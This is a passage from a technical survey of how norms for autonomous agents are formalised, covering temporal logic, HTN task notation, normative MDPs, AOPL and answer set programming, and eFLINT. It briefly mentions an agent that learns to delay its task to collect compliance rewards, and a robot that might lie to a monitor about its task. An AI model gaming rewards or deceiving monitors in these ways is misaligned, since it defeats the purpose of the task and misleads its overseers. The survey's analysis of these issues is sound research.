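Governatori also defines a compensation operator, ⊗. The formula φ ⊗ ψ is true if φ always holds, or if φ fails at some time and ψ holds then or later. The act becomes four formulas, in which A stands for collecting personal information, B for destroying it, C for having a court order and D for collecting medical information.

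| Formula | Intended meaning | In the company's case |
|---|---|---|
| ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B) | without a court order, collecting personal information is forbidden, but destroying it compensates | true, because B follows A |
| C → ◇A | a court order permits collecting personal information | true, because there is no court order |
| G¬A → G¬D | if collecting personal information is forbidden, so is collecting medical information | true, because A happens |
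| ◇A → ◇D | if collecting personal information is permitted, so is collecting medical information | true, because both A and D happen |

All four formulas are true, so the company appears to have complied. The mistake is in the third formula. It should ban collecting medical information when collecting personal information is forbidden, but its condition is that collecting personal information never happens. The company makes this condition false by breaking the first ban, so the second ban doesn't apply.

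The second formula is also wrong. If a company obtains a court order and then collects nothing, C is true and ◇A is false, so the company violates a rule that was meant to permit collection.

### The reply from Alechina, Dastani and Logan

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reject the translation of "obligatory" as "always true" and "permitted" as "eventually true". They think it was bound to fail, and that its failure does not show that LTL cannot express the act. Instead of translating each legal term, they write formulas that sort traces into three groups:

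- A trace is fully compliant if G(C ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬D)). At every moment there is a court order, or nobody collects anything.
- A trace is weakly compliant if ◇(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → ◇B) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D). Someone collects personal information illegally, but always destroys it later, and nobody collects medical information without a court order.
- A trace is in violation if ◇(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬◇B))). At some moment without a court order, someone collects medical information, or collects personal information and never destroys it.

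The first formula is slightly simplified. Every trace belongs to exactly one group. The company's trace is in violation because D is true at a moment when C is false, which is the verdict the lawyers gave.

Governatori's example does not affect the three formulas for the speed norm, for the same reason. They test what the robot does, and no part of them expresses that the robot has an obligation or a permission.

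Alechina and colleagues add that a real law would set a time limit for destroying the information. Without a limit, a monitor could never report that the company has failed to destroy it.

Their reply refutes the claim that LTL must give the wrong verdict. Governatori had already conceded that he had shown only that one formalisation fails, and that someone could work backwards from the lawful traces to suitable formulas. His remaining objection, which the reply does not answer, is that people would then have to do the legal reasoning before the logic could be useful. The act makes medical collection depend on *permission* to collect personal information, but their new formulas mention only a court order. They had worked out for themselves that the two conditions are equivalent.

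The difference matters when the law changes. Suppose parliament also permits the collection of personal information when the person consents. Under section 3 of the act, this automatically permits the collection of medical information too. In the LTL version, an editor has to notice the connection and revise the conditions for both A and D. Tuples such as ⟨F, ¬C, A⟩ and ⟨F, ¬C, D⟩ have the same weakness because their context conditions contain facts, not permissions.

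So the dispute is partly about what a norm representation should do. van Riemsdijk and colleagues contrast their own language, which directly describes how agents should behave, with temporal deontic logics, which are for reasoning about which norms are in force. Governatori wants the second kind of reasoning. Adding a deontic operator would not be enough, because he shows that the same problem arises in standard deontic logic. He conjectures that the problem affects any logic that treats an act as permitted when it occurs in at least one state that is more or less legal. A compensated violation occurs in such a state, so the logic wrongly classifies it as permitted.

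Governatori has maintained the objection. ACSW's *Professor Guido Governatori*, a conference page from 2017 or later, announces a talk arguing that temporal logic either misses some aspects of normative reasoning or conflicts with the expected legal outcomes.

Researchers have nevertheless used temporal logic to monitor parts of real privacy law. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) describes earlier work that formalised people's rights over their data and checked industrial logs for compliance. It also mentions temporal-logic policies with more than 1,000 binary operators, but these were extracted, with great care, from engineers' descriptions of a protocol. The paper reports no known study on that scale for legal provisions, and notes that earlier formalisations of privacy law often relied on interpretations specific to one application.

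## Conditions written as tasks or fully specified states

Oren and Meneguzzi write norms in the form X_y z, where the underscore marks a subscript. X is O or F, y is a task, and z is either a task or a complete state. For example, F_deliver cross would forbid a robot from crossing the aisle while it is making a delivery. The task y replaces the context condition γ, and z replaces the normative condition ν. The notation has no symbol for permission.

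Oren and Meneguzzi's paper appeared online in October 2020, but its newest references are from 2012. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) cites it as a 2013 workshop paper. Oren and Meneguzzi both co-wrote the 2016 paper, so the 2013 date is reliable.

### Tasks, methods and operators

The notation comes from hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, in which a planner breaks large tasks into smaller ones until only executable actions remain.

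- A task is something to do, such as travel(aberdeen, paris). A primitive task corresponds directly to an action.
- A method is one way of carrying out a task that is not primitive. It has a name, a task, preconditions, and a network of subtasks with constraints on their order.
- An operator describes an action by its preconditions and effects.

A task can have several methods. For example, an agent could travel between two cities by flying or by taking a train. Flying might involve buying a ticket, going to the airport and taking the flight. There are also several ways of going to the airport. The planner has to choose one method for each task and carry out all of its subtasks. An agent's plan library contains all the methods it can use.

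### When something occurs in the context of a task

A task z occurs in the context of y when z is a subtask of y, at any depth, and the agent executes the actions that make up z. A state z occurs in the context of y when the agent enters that state while executing the actions that make up y. The agent violates F_y z if z occurs in the context of y. It violates O_y z if it carries out y and z does not occur.

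Oren and Meneguzzi give the example of a ban on passing through London on any journey:

F_travel(X, Y) at(london)

Suppose an agent wants to travel from Aberdeen to Paris. The method fly(X, Y) requires the agent to be at X and some place Z to have connections to both X and Y. It consists of goto(X, Z) followed by goto(Z, Y).

1. The planner sets X to aberdeen and Y to paris. London has connections to both, so Z becomes london.
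2. The action goto(aberdeen, london) removes at(aberdeen) from the state and adds at(london).
3. The action goto(london, paris) removes at(london) and adds at(paris).

The agent enters London at the second step while carrying out travel(aberdeen, paris), so it violates the norm.

As written, the norm also forbids journeys that end in London, since those travellers enter London too. The notation has no way to state the exception Y ≠ london. The example also breaks the rule that z must be a task or a complete state, because at(london) is a single atom. A complete state would include the connections between cities and every other fact in the model.

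### Inferring norms from unused plans

Oren and Meneguzzi designed the notation for a newcomer that has to learn a society's norms by watching other agents. Agents with plan libraries can also use norms with activation and expiration formulas, as in *Nu-BDI* (Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2012). One of these norms forbids evacuating people to an area from the time it becomes unsafe until it is safe again.

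Tasks and complete states make learning easier because the newcomer has a finite list of candidate norms, and each plan it observes is evidence about particular entries. Suppose the warehouse robot's library has six tasks, any of which could be y. Then z could be one of the other five tasks or one of the sixteen states, which gives at most 6 × 21 = 126 obligations and as many prohibitions. In a norm tuple, γ and ν could each correspond to any of 65,536 sets of states, which gives about 4.3 billion pairs for each modality.

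The newcomer needs to know the plan library and have a plan recogniser, a program that works out an agent's tasks from its actions. The paper's recogniser treats actions like words and methods like grammar rules. Suppose task T1 consists of T2 followed by either T3 or T4, where T2 consists of actions a1 and a2, T3 of a3, and T4 of a4 and a5. An observer that sees a1, a2 and a3 can infer that the agent did T1 by doing T2 and then T3, and that it could have done T4 instead of T3.

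The basic algorithm assumes that nobody violates a norm. It starts with every possible obligation as a candidate and no prohibitions. For each run it observes, it does the following:

1. It recognises the agent's plan.
2. For each task t in the plan, it lists the subtasks and states that occurred during t. It marks all of them as not prohibited in the context of t.
3. It removes every candidate obligation with context t that is not on this list. It keeps obligations whose contexts did not arise in the run.
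4. It finds other plans that would have achieved the same goal from the same starting state. If one of them includes something that the agent avoided, that becomes a candidate prohibition, unless a run has shown that it is allowed.

In the paper's example, an agent performs the primitive tasks t3, t4, t6, t7 and t8. The recogniser infers that the agent was doing t1, which included t2 and t5, and that t3 and t4 were parts of t2. The candidate obligations include O_t1 t2, O_t2 t3 and O_t2 t4. An alternative plan for t1 uses t9 and t10, so the algorithm adds the prohibitions F_t1 t9 and F_t1 t10.

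The text of the example then goes further than the algorithm by using the alternative plan to prune some obligations, and O_t2 t3 is missing from the shortened list. The algorithm would remove O_t2 t3 only if an agent carried out t2 without t3. The algorithm's rule is better, because an unused plan that omits t3 is not evidence against an obligation to do t3. The obligation may be why no agent used the plan.

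The algorithm still makes some mistakes even if all agents comply. If every delivery plan in the library begins with loading, the algorithm will always report an obligation to load, although the robot has no other choice. It can also report a ban on a place that agents cannot reach without breaking another ban. Oren and Meneguzzi consider this second mistake harmless in practice, since a compliant agent could not go there anyway.

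Observed behaviour is also not always enough to tell norms apart. Cranefield and colleagues give the example of a journey from a to d that can go through either b or c, so a ban on moving from a to b has the same effect as an obligation to move from a to c. The two norms would differ in effect only if there were a third route.

### Allowing for violations

In the basic algorithm, a single violation of an obligation permanently removes it from the candidates, and a single violation of a prohibition marks the forbidden thing as allowed. A second version therefore counts the evidence for and against each candidate. It accepts a norm if the ratio of the two counts exceeds a threshold chosen by the designer, or if there is evidence for the norm and none against it. A prohibition needs no evidence in its favour, so a newcomer treats anything it has never seen as potentially forbidden. If an obligation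 and a prohibition with the same y and z both pass, the algorithm discards both.

The printed procedure never increases the count against an obligation, a slip that defeats its purpose. Suppose the operator forbids crossing the aisle during deliveries, and nine robots take a detour while one crosses. Each time a robot takes the detour, the only alternative plan is to cross. The threshold is 0.5 for both kinds of norm.

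| Candidate | Evidence for | Evidence against, as printed | Evidence against, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| F_deliver cross | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| O_deliver cross | 1 | 0 | 9 |

With the algorithm as printed, the prohibition passes with a ratio of 9, but the obligation also passes because no evidence is counted against it. The algorithm then discards both, so a single violation stops it from detecting a ban that nine robots followed. Adding one to the count against O_y z whenever an agent carries out y without z corrects this. The obligation then has a ratio of 1/9 and fails, and the algorithm keeps the prohibition.

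### How well the method works

The paper reports no measured results, but it briefly describes an unpublished trial in which a newcomer watched drivers on a simulated road network. The newcomer identified the prohibited and obligatory places and actions when every driver complied, but inferred false obligations when it had seen only a few runs. The norms in the trial applied to whole plans and had no context y, so the trial did not test the part of the notation that depends on tasks.

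Lazzarin's (2013) master's thesis, *Norm Recognition in Multi-agents Systems*, which Oren supervised, tested a simpler version in which norms forbid particular roads. The simulated network had 16 junctions, 30 permitted roads and 5 forbidden ones, and the observed agents never broke a norm. The results depended on how often the observer saw each agent's position.

| Observer sees | Forbidden roads identified, out of 5 |
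|---|---|
| every move | nearly all |
| every second move | 3.7 on average |
| every third move | 1.4 on average |
| every fourth move | usually 0 or 1 |

When the observer missed moves, it often had to guess which of several paths an agent had taken. After one wrong guess that included a forbidden road, it marked that road as permitted for the rest of the trial.

Cranefield and colleagues later compared the threshold version with their own method on a random graph of 35 places. They measured how many of the newcomer's plans complied with the real norms (precision) and how many of the compliant plans it would still use (recall). For the threshold version, both measures had fallen to zero by the fifth observation, whether violations were rare or constant. They explain that the algorithm infers too many norms and so rejects compliant plans. They also consider it too memory-intensive for any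 domain of reasonable size.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair, as they acknowledge, because the experiment used the kinds of norms their method looks for. The error in the counting procedure would also make the algorithm keep too many obligations, but the results don't show whether the program they tested contained that error.

### Are tasks equivalent to state formulas?

Oren and Meneguzzi claim that their notation has the same net effect as state formulas, because tasks and states also represent subsets of the state space. The following counterexample is original to this report. Suppose a company forbids its employees to pass through London on training trips but allows it on sales trips. Two employees are in London in physically identical situations, one on a training trip and the other on a sales trip. Only the employee on the training trip has violated the norm, but a formula about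 the physical state must hold for both employees or for neither.

The claim holds for prohibitions if the state includes the current task. The company could add an atom for being on a training trip and write ⟨F, training, at(london)⟩. This identifies violations correctly as long as no training trip starts in London, because the original notation counts only states the agent enters during the task.

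The current task alone is not enough to represent an obligation. For example, O_deliver weigh means that a robot must visit a weighing station during each delivery, but the tuple ⟨O, delivering, weighing⟩ would require it to be on the scales throughout the delivery. In general, O_y z is an achievement obligation whose deadline is the end of y, so the state must also record whether z has already occurred. A longer tuple with activation and expiry conditions matches O_y z more closely than the three-part tuple does.

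Oren and Meneguzzi also claim, more narrowly, that the notation can encode every norm their algorithm can detect. The counterexample does not affect this claim, because the newcomer learns from the plan recogniser which task each agent is carrying out.

A monitor would also need to know the robot's task. A camera can show that a robot is in the aisle, but not whether it is making a delivery or going to recharge. In an open system, the monitor cannot rely on the robot's own report, because a robot breaking the rule has a reason to lie about its task. State formulas about places and speeds avoid this problem.

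### The cost of complete states

The speed norm is awkward to write in this notation because a person can enter the aisle whatever the robot is doing. The operator would need a task that covers all the robot's activities, such as "work", and a separate ban for each state that violates the norm:

- F_work {aisle, person}
- F_work {aisle, person, carry}

Adding sixteen more atoms for doors, batteries and so on would turn the two bans into 131,072. A newcomer would have to learn each one separately. It could infer nothing about {aisle, person, carry} from seeing robots avoid {aisle, person}, although anyone who understood the norm would expect it to cover both.

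Splitting an obligation in this way changes its meaning. Suppose a robot must be slow at least once during each delivery. Reaching any one of eight of the sixteen states would satisfy this obligation, but the notation cannot express that choice. Eight separate obligations would require the robot to pass through all eight states.

The representation also cannot express contrary-to-duty norms, such as a duty to pay compensation after a violation. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge this limitation and propose richer context conditions as future work.

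### Normative Markov decision processes

Complete states are more useful when a planner already has to consider every state. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model for planning when actions have uncertain results. It specifies the states, the actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and the reward for each step. A policy assigns an action to every state, and solving an MDP means finding a policy with the highest expected total reward, where later rewards usually count for less.

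*Reasoning about Norm Compliance with Rational Agents* (Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski, 2010) presents an early version in which each norm obliges or prohibits one action in one state. The speed norm would become four norms. Two would oblige a fast robot beside a person to brake, one for loaded robots and one for unloaded robots, and two would likewise prohibit a slow robot beside a person from accelerating. To help agents estimate the value of a contract before signing it, Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues later introduced the normative Markov decision process, which adds norms and sanctions to an MDP.

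Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi (2014), in *Analyzing the Tradeoff between Efficiency and Cost of Norm Enforcement in Stochastic Environments*, define a norm as ⟨δ, X, E, σ⟩, where δ is obligation or prohibition, X is the set of states in which the norm applies, E is the subset of X that the norm obliges or prohibits, and σ is the sanction. The violating states are E for a prohibition and X \ E, the states in X but not in E, for an obligation. For the speed norm, X contains the four states in which the robot shares the aisle with someone, and E contains the two of these in which it is slow. The other two are the same violations as before.

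In general, X is the set of states that satisfy γ, and E is the set of states that satisfy γ ∧ ν, so this format makes the same distinctions as the three-part tuple.

The sanction has two parts, a penalty for each state and a function that gives the state the system moves the offender to. The operator could fine a speeding robot 10 when it is empty and 50 when it is loaded, then force it to slow down. Another function gives the probability of detecting each violation in each state. If the monitor catches one in ten loaded robots that speed, the expected fine is 5. A loaded robot that maximizes its reward will then speed whenever the time saved is worth more than the expected loss from the fine and the forced slowdown.

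Fagundes and colleagues used this model to simulate traffic in eight lanes, each with an obligatory direction. With ten agents, fines brought in more than enforcement cost when the probability of detecting a violation was below about 9%. Profit was highest at 3%, but they warn that such weak enforcement may leave many coordination problems. Another article, *Design and evaluation of norm-aware agents based on Normative Markov Decision Processes* (Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues, 2016), compares self-interested agents with ones that always comply, and uses the model to measure how much an agent loses by obeying a norm.

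A designer could instead reward compliance, but this can go wrong when the norm seldom applies. AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) describes an agent that gets a reward whenever an if-then rule about pedestrians is true. The rule is also true when no pedestrians are present, so the agent may learn to delay its task and collect rewards for doing nothing. The researchers therefore punished violations instead. For the speed norm, a designer following this approach would penalize the robot in two states rather than reward it in fourteen.

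Norms can also make an MDP much larger. If the state has to record whether each of ten norms is active, the sixteen warehouse states become 16 × 2¹⁰ = 16,384. *A Computational Framework for Integrating Task Planning and Norm Aware Reasoning* (Krishnamoorthy, Luo and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by computing a separate policy for each combination of norms that can be active together. The robot switches policies when the active norms change. The method saves little if most norms can be active at once. Switching can also trap the robot between two states, with each policy sending it back to the other state. When the robot detects such a loop, it uses a policy computed for both sets of norms.

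Norms for MDPs can be written as formulas of linear temporal logic instead of sets of states, as Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) do in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*.

### When listing states is practical

A program can store a set of states as a string of bits, one for each state. In the warehouse example, each set takes 16 bits. With twenty atoms, each set takes about 131 kilobytes, which is manageable, but with forty it takes about 137 gigabytes. The limit for people is much lower, because nobody could usefully proofread a list of even a few thousand states.

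The designer can still write a formula and let the program generate the set. Fagundes and colleagues do something similar in their traffic experiment, where they specify X and E with the short conditions LANE=X (here X is a lane number) and DIRECTION=Y. People write and check the condition, and the set generated from it defines the norm's meaning.

Listing cases by hand makes sense when they have nothing in common. In the simulation in Lazzarin's thesis, the five forbidden roads were chosen at random, so no general condition would describe them more briefly than naming all five.

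## Norms as rules in logic programs and action languages

A logic program consists of facts and if-then rules, and software called a solver works out what follows from them. A designer can represent norms as rules whose conclusions are obligations or permissions. The solver then derives, for example, that a robot must brake, just as it derives any other fact, and further rules can build on or override that conclusion.

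### Obligations in the event calculus

The event calculus is a way of reasoning about events and their effects in a logic program. It uses fluents, which are facts that can change over time, and holdsAt(f, T) means that the fluent f is true at time T. Aldewereld and colleagues discuss a protocol by Artikis and others in which a chairperson decides which agent has "the floor". In slightly simplified notation, one of its rules derives

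holdsAt(obl(C, revoke_floor), T)

when all of these conditions are true:

- C has the role of chair
- agent S has the floor at time T
- the best candidate at time T is S′
- S and S′ are different agents

The chair therefore has to take back the floor as soon as someone else becomes the best candidate. If the current holder becomes the best candidate again, the obligation ends without anyone cancelling it.

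The protocol has similar fluents for permissions, powers, practical abilities and sanctions. It has none for prohibitions, because it forbids every action it does not permit.

Aldewereld and colleagues have two complaints about this approach. First, an obligation does not include its deadline. If the robot must recharge by noon, the fluent obl(robot, recharge) gives only the task. The time is in another rule that records a violation after noon, so an agent needs to see both. Second, the approach has "no concrete definition of a norm". They could translate the chairperson rule into their own format, but could not conclude that every norm written in this style would translate.

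### AOPL

*Authorization and Obligation Policies in Dynamic Systems* (Gelfond and Lobo, 2008) introduced AOPL (Authorization and Obligation Policy Language), a language for such rules. The designer describes the world separately in an action language, which specifies when each action is possible and what it changes. Anything an action does not affect stays the same. This description defines the possible states and transitions, and the AOPL policy determines which actions are permitted or obligatory in each state.

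The conclusion of a rule can be permitted(e), ¬permitted(e), obl(e) or ¬obl(e), where e is an action. It can also be obl(¬e), which means that the agent must refrain from e, or ¬obl(¬e). Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, describe three kinds of statement:

- A strict rule, "conclusion if condition", always applies when its condition is true.
- A defeasible rule, "d: normally conclusion if condition", can have exceptions. The letter d is a label.
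- A preference, prefer(d₂, d₁), makes rule d₂ override rule d₁ when the condition of d₂ is true.

A strict rule also overrides any defeasible rule with the opposite conclusion.

#### The robot and the fire alarm

AOPL obligations concern actions, so the speed norm has to require braking rather than being slow. Suppose the operator wants to suspend this duty during a fire alarm:

- d₁: normally obl(brake) if aisle, person, ¬slow
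- d₂: normally ¬obl(brake) if alarm
- prefer(d₂, d₁)

A robot that is already slow needs another rule, such as obl(¬accelerate) if aisle, person, slow. In the state {aisle, person, alarm}, the solver decides whether the robot must brake as follows:

1. The conditions of d₁ and d₂ are both true.
2. The operator prefers d₂, so d₁ does not apply.
3. No other rule requires braking, so d₂ applies and the solver derives ¬obl(brake).

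When the alarm stops, the condition of d₂ becomes false and d₁ applies again, without anyone having to restore the speed norm. The method of Vasconcelos and colleagues needs a history of the norm set to undo an exemption.

AOPL translates the policy into answer set programming (ASP). An answer set is a consistent set of conclusions that the rules support, and a program can have one, several or none. The result for the robot depends on how the operator writes the two rules.

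| Speed rule | Alarm rule | Preference | Result in {aisle, person, alarm} |
|---|---|---|---|
| defeasible | defeasible | prefer(d₂, d₁) | no duty to brake |
| defeasible | defeasible | none | two answer sets, one with the duty and one without |
| defeasible | strict | none needed | no duty to brake |
| strict | strict | not allowed | no answer set |

Gelfond and Lobo call a policy consistent if it has at least one answer set in every state, and categorical if it has exactly one. The second version in the table is consistent but not categorical. Tummala and Inclezan regard such ambiguity as a sign of a badly written policy.

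An exception to an exception needs some care. Suppose the operator decides that robots must still brake during fire drills, and adds a preferred rule:

- d₃: normally obl(brake) if aisle, person, ¬slow, alarm, drill
- prefer(d₃, d₂)

During a drill, d₃ overrides d₂, but d₁ does not come back into force. In Tummala and Inclezan's translation, d₁ is out of force whenever d₂'s condition is true, even if d₂ itself does not apply. The robot has to brake because of d₃, so a penalty the operator attached only to d₁ would not apply if the robot failed to brake.

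#### "Not permitted" and "obliged not to"

In standard deontic logic, an action is not permitted exactly when the agent has an obligation to refrain from it. AOPL does not assume this, so ¬permitted(e) does not imply obl(¬e), or the reverse. Tummala and Inclezan believe that Gelfond and Lobo wanted to leave room for different interpretations. A designer who wants the two to be equivalent can add a pair of rules:

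- ¬permitted(e) if obl(¬e)
- obl(¬e) if ¬permitted(e)

Without them, the same policy can oblige an agent to do something and forbid it. For example, braking may be dangerous with an unstable load:

- obl(brake) if aisle, person, ¬slow
- ¬permitted(brake) if carry

In the state {aisle, person, carry}, the solver derives both obl(brake) and ¬permitted(brake), which is called a modality conflict. The policy has exactly one answer set, so it counts as consistent and categorical even though the robot cannot comply with it.

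Adding the pair of rules makes the conflict easier to see, because the solver now also derives obl(¬brake). It still finds an answer set, since only obl(brake) and ¬obl(brake) formally contradict each other. The designer therefore has to search for these conflicts separately. Preferences do not help either, because they only rank permissions against permissions or obligations against obligations. In *APIA* (2021), which describes an agent architecture, Meyer and Inclezan also note that AOPL does not address how the two kinds of policy interact when they concern the same action.

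The two kinds of policy also have different measures of compliance. An agent either complies with an obligation or does not, but an action can be explicitly permitted, explicitly forbidden or neither. The last case, which Tummala and Inclezan call underspecified, corresponds to weak permission.

These categories work poorly when an agent does several things at once. A combined action is defined as non-compliant with the permissions only if every part of it is forbidden. If a robot accelerates illegally while sounding its horn, which is permitted, the combined action falls into none of the categories. Checking each action separately avoids this problem.

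### Behaviour modes, penalties and explanations

Several recent papers extend AOPL to agents that sometimes break rules. Harders and Inclezan introduced three behaviour modes in 2023. An agent in Safe mode prefers explicitly permitted actions, even if they make its plan longer. In Normal mode it prioritizes a short plan. Neither mode allows forbidden actions. An agent in Risky mode ignores the policy and takes the shortest plan that reaches its goal.

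Glaze and Inclezan (2025), in *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents*, let a human controller change the mode while the agent is working. They tested this on a simulated mining robot that has to collect gold, silver and iron, in that order, from a grid of nine locations. The Safe robot must also avoid medium-risk and high-risk locations, and the Normal robot must avoid high-risk ones. In one scenario, the plans have these lengths:

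| Mode | Actions in the plan |
|---|---|
| Safe | 14 |
| Normal | 12 |
| Risky | 7 |
| Safe, then Normal from step 3, then Risky from step 7 | 10 |

The program evaluates each action under the mode in force at the time, just as new laws usually don't apply to past conduct. The robot does not plan for a possible change of mode. In another scenario, the silver is in a medium-risk location, so the Safe robot collects the gold and then waits until someone switches it to another mode. The solver must run again after each switch. On a second set of problems, in which an agent moves between rooms, planning took about 7 to 10 seconds without a switch and 13 to 16 seconds with one.

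Risky mode does not distinguish minor violations from serious ones. Tummala and Inclezan therefore add statements of the form penalty(r, p), which impose p penalty points at each step where an agent breaks rule r. Their main example is a self-driving car in a small town, subject to eleven policy rules. Exceeding the speed limit adds one to three points, depending on the speed, and ignoring a "Do not enter" sign adds three.

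The car normally puts avoiding penalties ahead of saving time, but in an emergency it does the opposite. On one trip, the emergency plan takes 30 units of time and incurs 15 penalty points, while the normal plan takes 67 units and incurs none.

This ordering creates a problem when people are in danger. Tummala and Inclezan suggest raising the penalty for ignoring pedestrians from 3 points to 50, but in an emergency even 50 points would count for less than one unit of time. They therefore add a constraint that rejects every plan with such a penalty. If every possible plan would harm someone, the controller can replace the constraint with an instruction to minimise these violations ahead of everything else.

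In one test, the new program stopped for pedestrians and needed three steps, while the 2023 program drove on and needed two. The 2023 program also sometimes drove at 5 mph on a 25 mph road, because it counted steps rather than time. The new program was faster on the room problems, taking under half a second instead of two to four seconds. It was slower on the traffic problems, where it also had to choose speeds. An improved version took between 2.6 and 6 seconds on these, and the 2023 program took less than 2.

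Penalties can also help explain an agent's choices. In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, Merhout and Inclezan (2026) built a program that schedules hospital nurses under twenty policies. A user can ask why a nurse called Zelda had a particular Saturday off. The program adds a constraint that rules out that day off, makes a new schedule and reports which policies the new schedule violates. In this case, Zelda would lose her preferred day off.

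Twelve people judged two of these explanations. For each one, 75% found it made sense immediately. Five wanted more information about the second, which concerned a nurse called Howard.

Howard's explanation is also too strong. The program stopped the solver at a time limit, before it had finished searching for the best alternative schedule, and used the latest schedule it had found. The explanation says that "all possible schedules would violate policies", which an unfinished search cannot establish. A note says that other schedules might violate different policies, but it doesn't mention that some schedule might violate none.

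### Norms as constraints in answer set programming

Gupta and colleagues use ASP without AOPL. They treat each norm as a constraint that rejects unacceptable possible worlds. The speed norm would be

`:- aisle, person, not slow.`

This rejects any world in which the robot shares the aisle with someone and the solver cannot establish that the robot is slow. Here "not" is negation as failure, whereas "-slow" means that slow is definitely false.

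If the robot speeds past someone, this constraint rules out the actual world, so the program has no answer set and yields no conclusions about the robot. Gupta and colleagues therefore let certain conditions disable a constraint. In one example, a man must return a borrowed car, but the duty lapses if the car is wrecked.

Switching off a constraint suits excuses better than violations. In Chisholm's puzzle, the program avoids the contradiction by dropping the man's duty to help his neighbours when he stays at home. If his choices are left open, two worlds remain, one in which he goes and tells his neighbours and one in which he stays at home and keeps quiet. The basic program does not mark the second as worse, although he has failed to help. A longer version records the lapse with the atom ignore_obligation, which is true when he stays at home.

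Permissions are a more serious problem. A permission to carry a load becomes `:- -carry.`, which rejects every world in which the robot is definitely not carrying one. In a complete state, where each atom is either true or definitely false, this has the same effect as an obligation to carry one.

AOPL avoids both problems. Merhout and Inclezan point out that even a strict AOPL rule does not exclude the worlds in which an agent breaks it, so a planner can still consider those worlds and add up the penalties.

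### Obligations in the situation calculus

The situation calculus is a logic that represents a situation as a sequence of actions starting from an initial situation S₀. The term do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026) extends the calculus to actions that create obligations for the agents who perform them. Its example is an employee who opens a door.

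| Action | Effect on the employee's duties |
|---|---|
| go to the door | none |
| unlock it | creates a duty to have the door locked |
| lock it | ends that duty and creates a duty to notify a manager |
| notify the manager | ends the duty to notify |

Something is obligatory in a situation s if it is true in every situation s′ that a relation O links to s. Actions change O, and one formula specifies how. This formula also addresses the frame problem, the difficulty of stating what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unaffected fact. For example, walking away from an unlocked door should not cancel the duty to lock it.

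Kalala and colleagues state as a theorem that an obligation begins with the action that produces it and lasts until an action makes the required fact true. To check whether an agent has an obligation after a series of actions, a program can remove the actions one at a time until the question concerns only the initial situation, S₀.

This account suits achievement obligations, such as locking a door, but not the stricter reading of the speed norm. Once the robot brakes, the required fact is true and the obligation ends, so the robot could speed up again beside the same person. The account also assigns each new duty to the agent who acts, so it could cover a robot that enters an occupied aisle, but not one that acquires a duty because a person steps in front of it. Kalala and colleagues leave violations, and the duties that follow from them, to future work.

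### eFLINT

eFLINT is a programming language for norms from laws, contracts and organisations' policies. Its designers review it in *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2025). They intend it for software experts, and have a separate language, FLINT, for legal experts. The review draws on eleven software systems that use eFLINT, one of which is in regular operation.

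A specification declares types of facts, actions and duties. In the review's auction example, the declaration of the duty to pay begins:

`Duty payment-duty Holder bidder Claimant auctioneer`

The rest of the declaration adds the price and a condition under which the duty counts as violated.

The auctioneer, David, offers a watch with a minimum price of 100. Each raised hand counts as a bid, and each bid after the first adds 20. After five bids, the last of them from Bob, David ends the bidding. This action creates payment-duty(Bob, David, 180). (The text of the review gives the price as 140, which would be correct for steps of 10, but the code uses 20.)

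eFLINT also separates power from permission. If an agent performs an institutional action without permission, the program records a violation but the action still takes effect, as when Singh's system administrator creates an unapproved account.

A duty in eFLINT resembles a norm instance because it records who owes what to whom, but it still does not include the time limit for payment. The duty is violated when the fact undue-payment-delay is true, and another part of the program has to set that fact. The example also uses a single fact for all payments, so if Bob paid late for the watch, another bidder's duty to pay for a clock would count as violated too. A designer could fix both faults by adding a deadline to the duty and naming the bidder in the fact.

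### Rules compared with tuples

Exceptions are easier to add with rules than with tuples. With tuples, the operator has to edit the context condition, add a slot for exceptions or store priorities elsewhere. In AOPL, the fire safety officer can add the exception as d₂, with a preference for it over d₁, without changing d₁.

Rules can also derive one norm from another, which neither tuples nor the temporal formulas of Alechina and colleagues can do for Governatori's fictional privacy act, where permission to collect medical information depends on permission to collect personal information. AOPL allows a condition to mention permissions, so the main provisions could be:

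- normally ¬permitted(collect-personal)
- permitted(collect-personal) if court-order
- ¬permitted(collect-medical) if ¬permitted(collect-personal)
- permitted(collect-medical) if permitted(collect-personal)

A company without a court order may collect neither kind of information. If it collects both anyway, the ban on collecting medical information still applies, because the ban's condition concerns what the company *may* do, not what it does. If parliament later allows collection with consent, an editor need only add "permitted(collect-personal) if consent", and the last rule extends the permission to medical information. The defence of destroying the personal information would need further rules.

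A programmer would have to extend the general rules in Tummala and Inclezan's AOPL translation to handle this policy, because those rules test only conditions about the environment and treat any others as satisfied.

The disadvantage of rules is that a norm is no longer a single object, as Aldewereld and colleagues found with the event calculus. The speed norm consists of d₁, its exceptions, the preferences between them and the ban on accelerating. A newly arrived robot that is sent only d₁ will brake for people during a fire alarm. To send the whole norm, the operator has to find every rule about braking or accelerating and every rule that affects the conditions of those rules.

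Norms written as AOPL rules are harder to compare than tuples. Two AOPL rules with identical wording can have different effects in different policies, because other rules may override them. Two tuples have the same violations if their conditions pick out the same violating states, and a program can check this without looking at any other norm. Tuples have a milder version of the AOPL problem when one norm is a permission that overrides another.

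Labels restore some of what is lost when a norm is written as rules. Tummala and Inclezan give every rule a label, including strict ones, so a program can list the rules, attach penalties to them and report which ones an agent broke. But each label identifies only one rule, and the rule labelled d₁ is only part of the speed norm.

A designer can also store norms as tuples and generate rules from them when running a solver. For the speed norm, the program would use the action description to find that braking makes the robot slow and accelerating makes it fast, then produce a duty to brake and a ban on accelerating. Converting rules back into tuples is harder, because the rules do not show which ones belong to the same norm.

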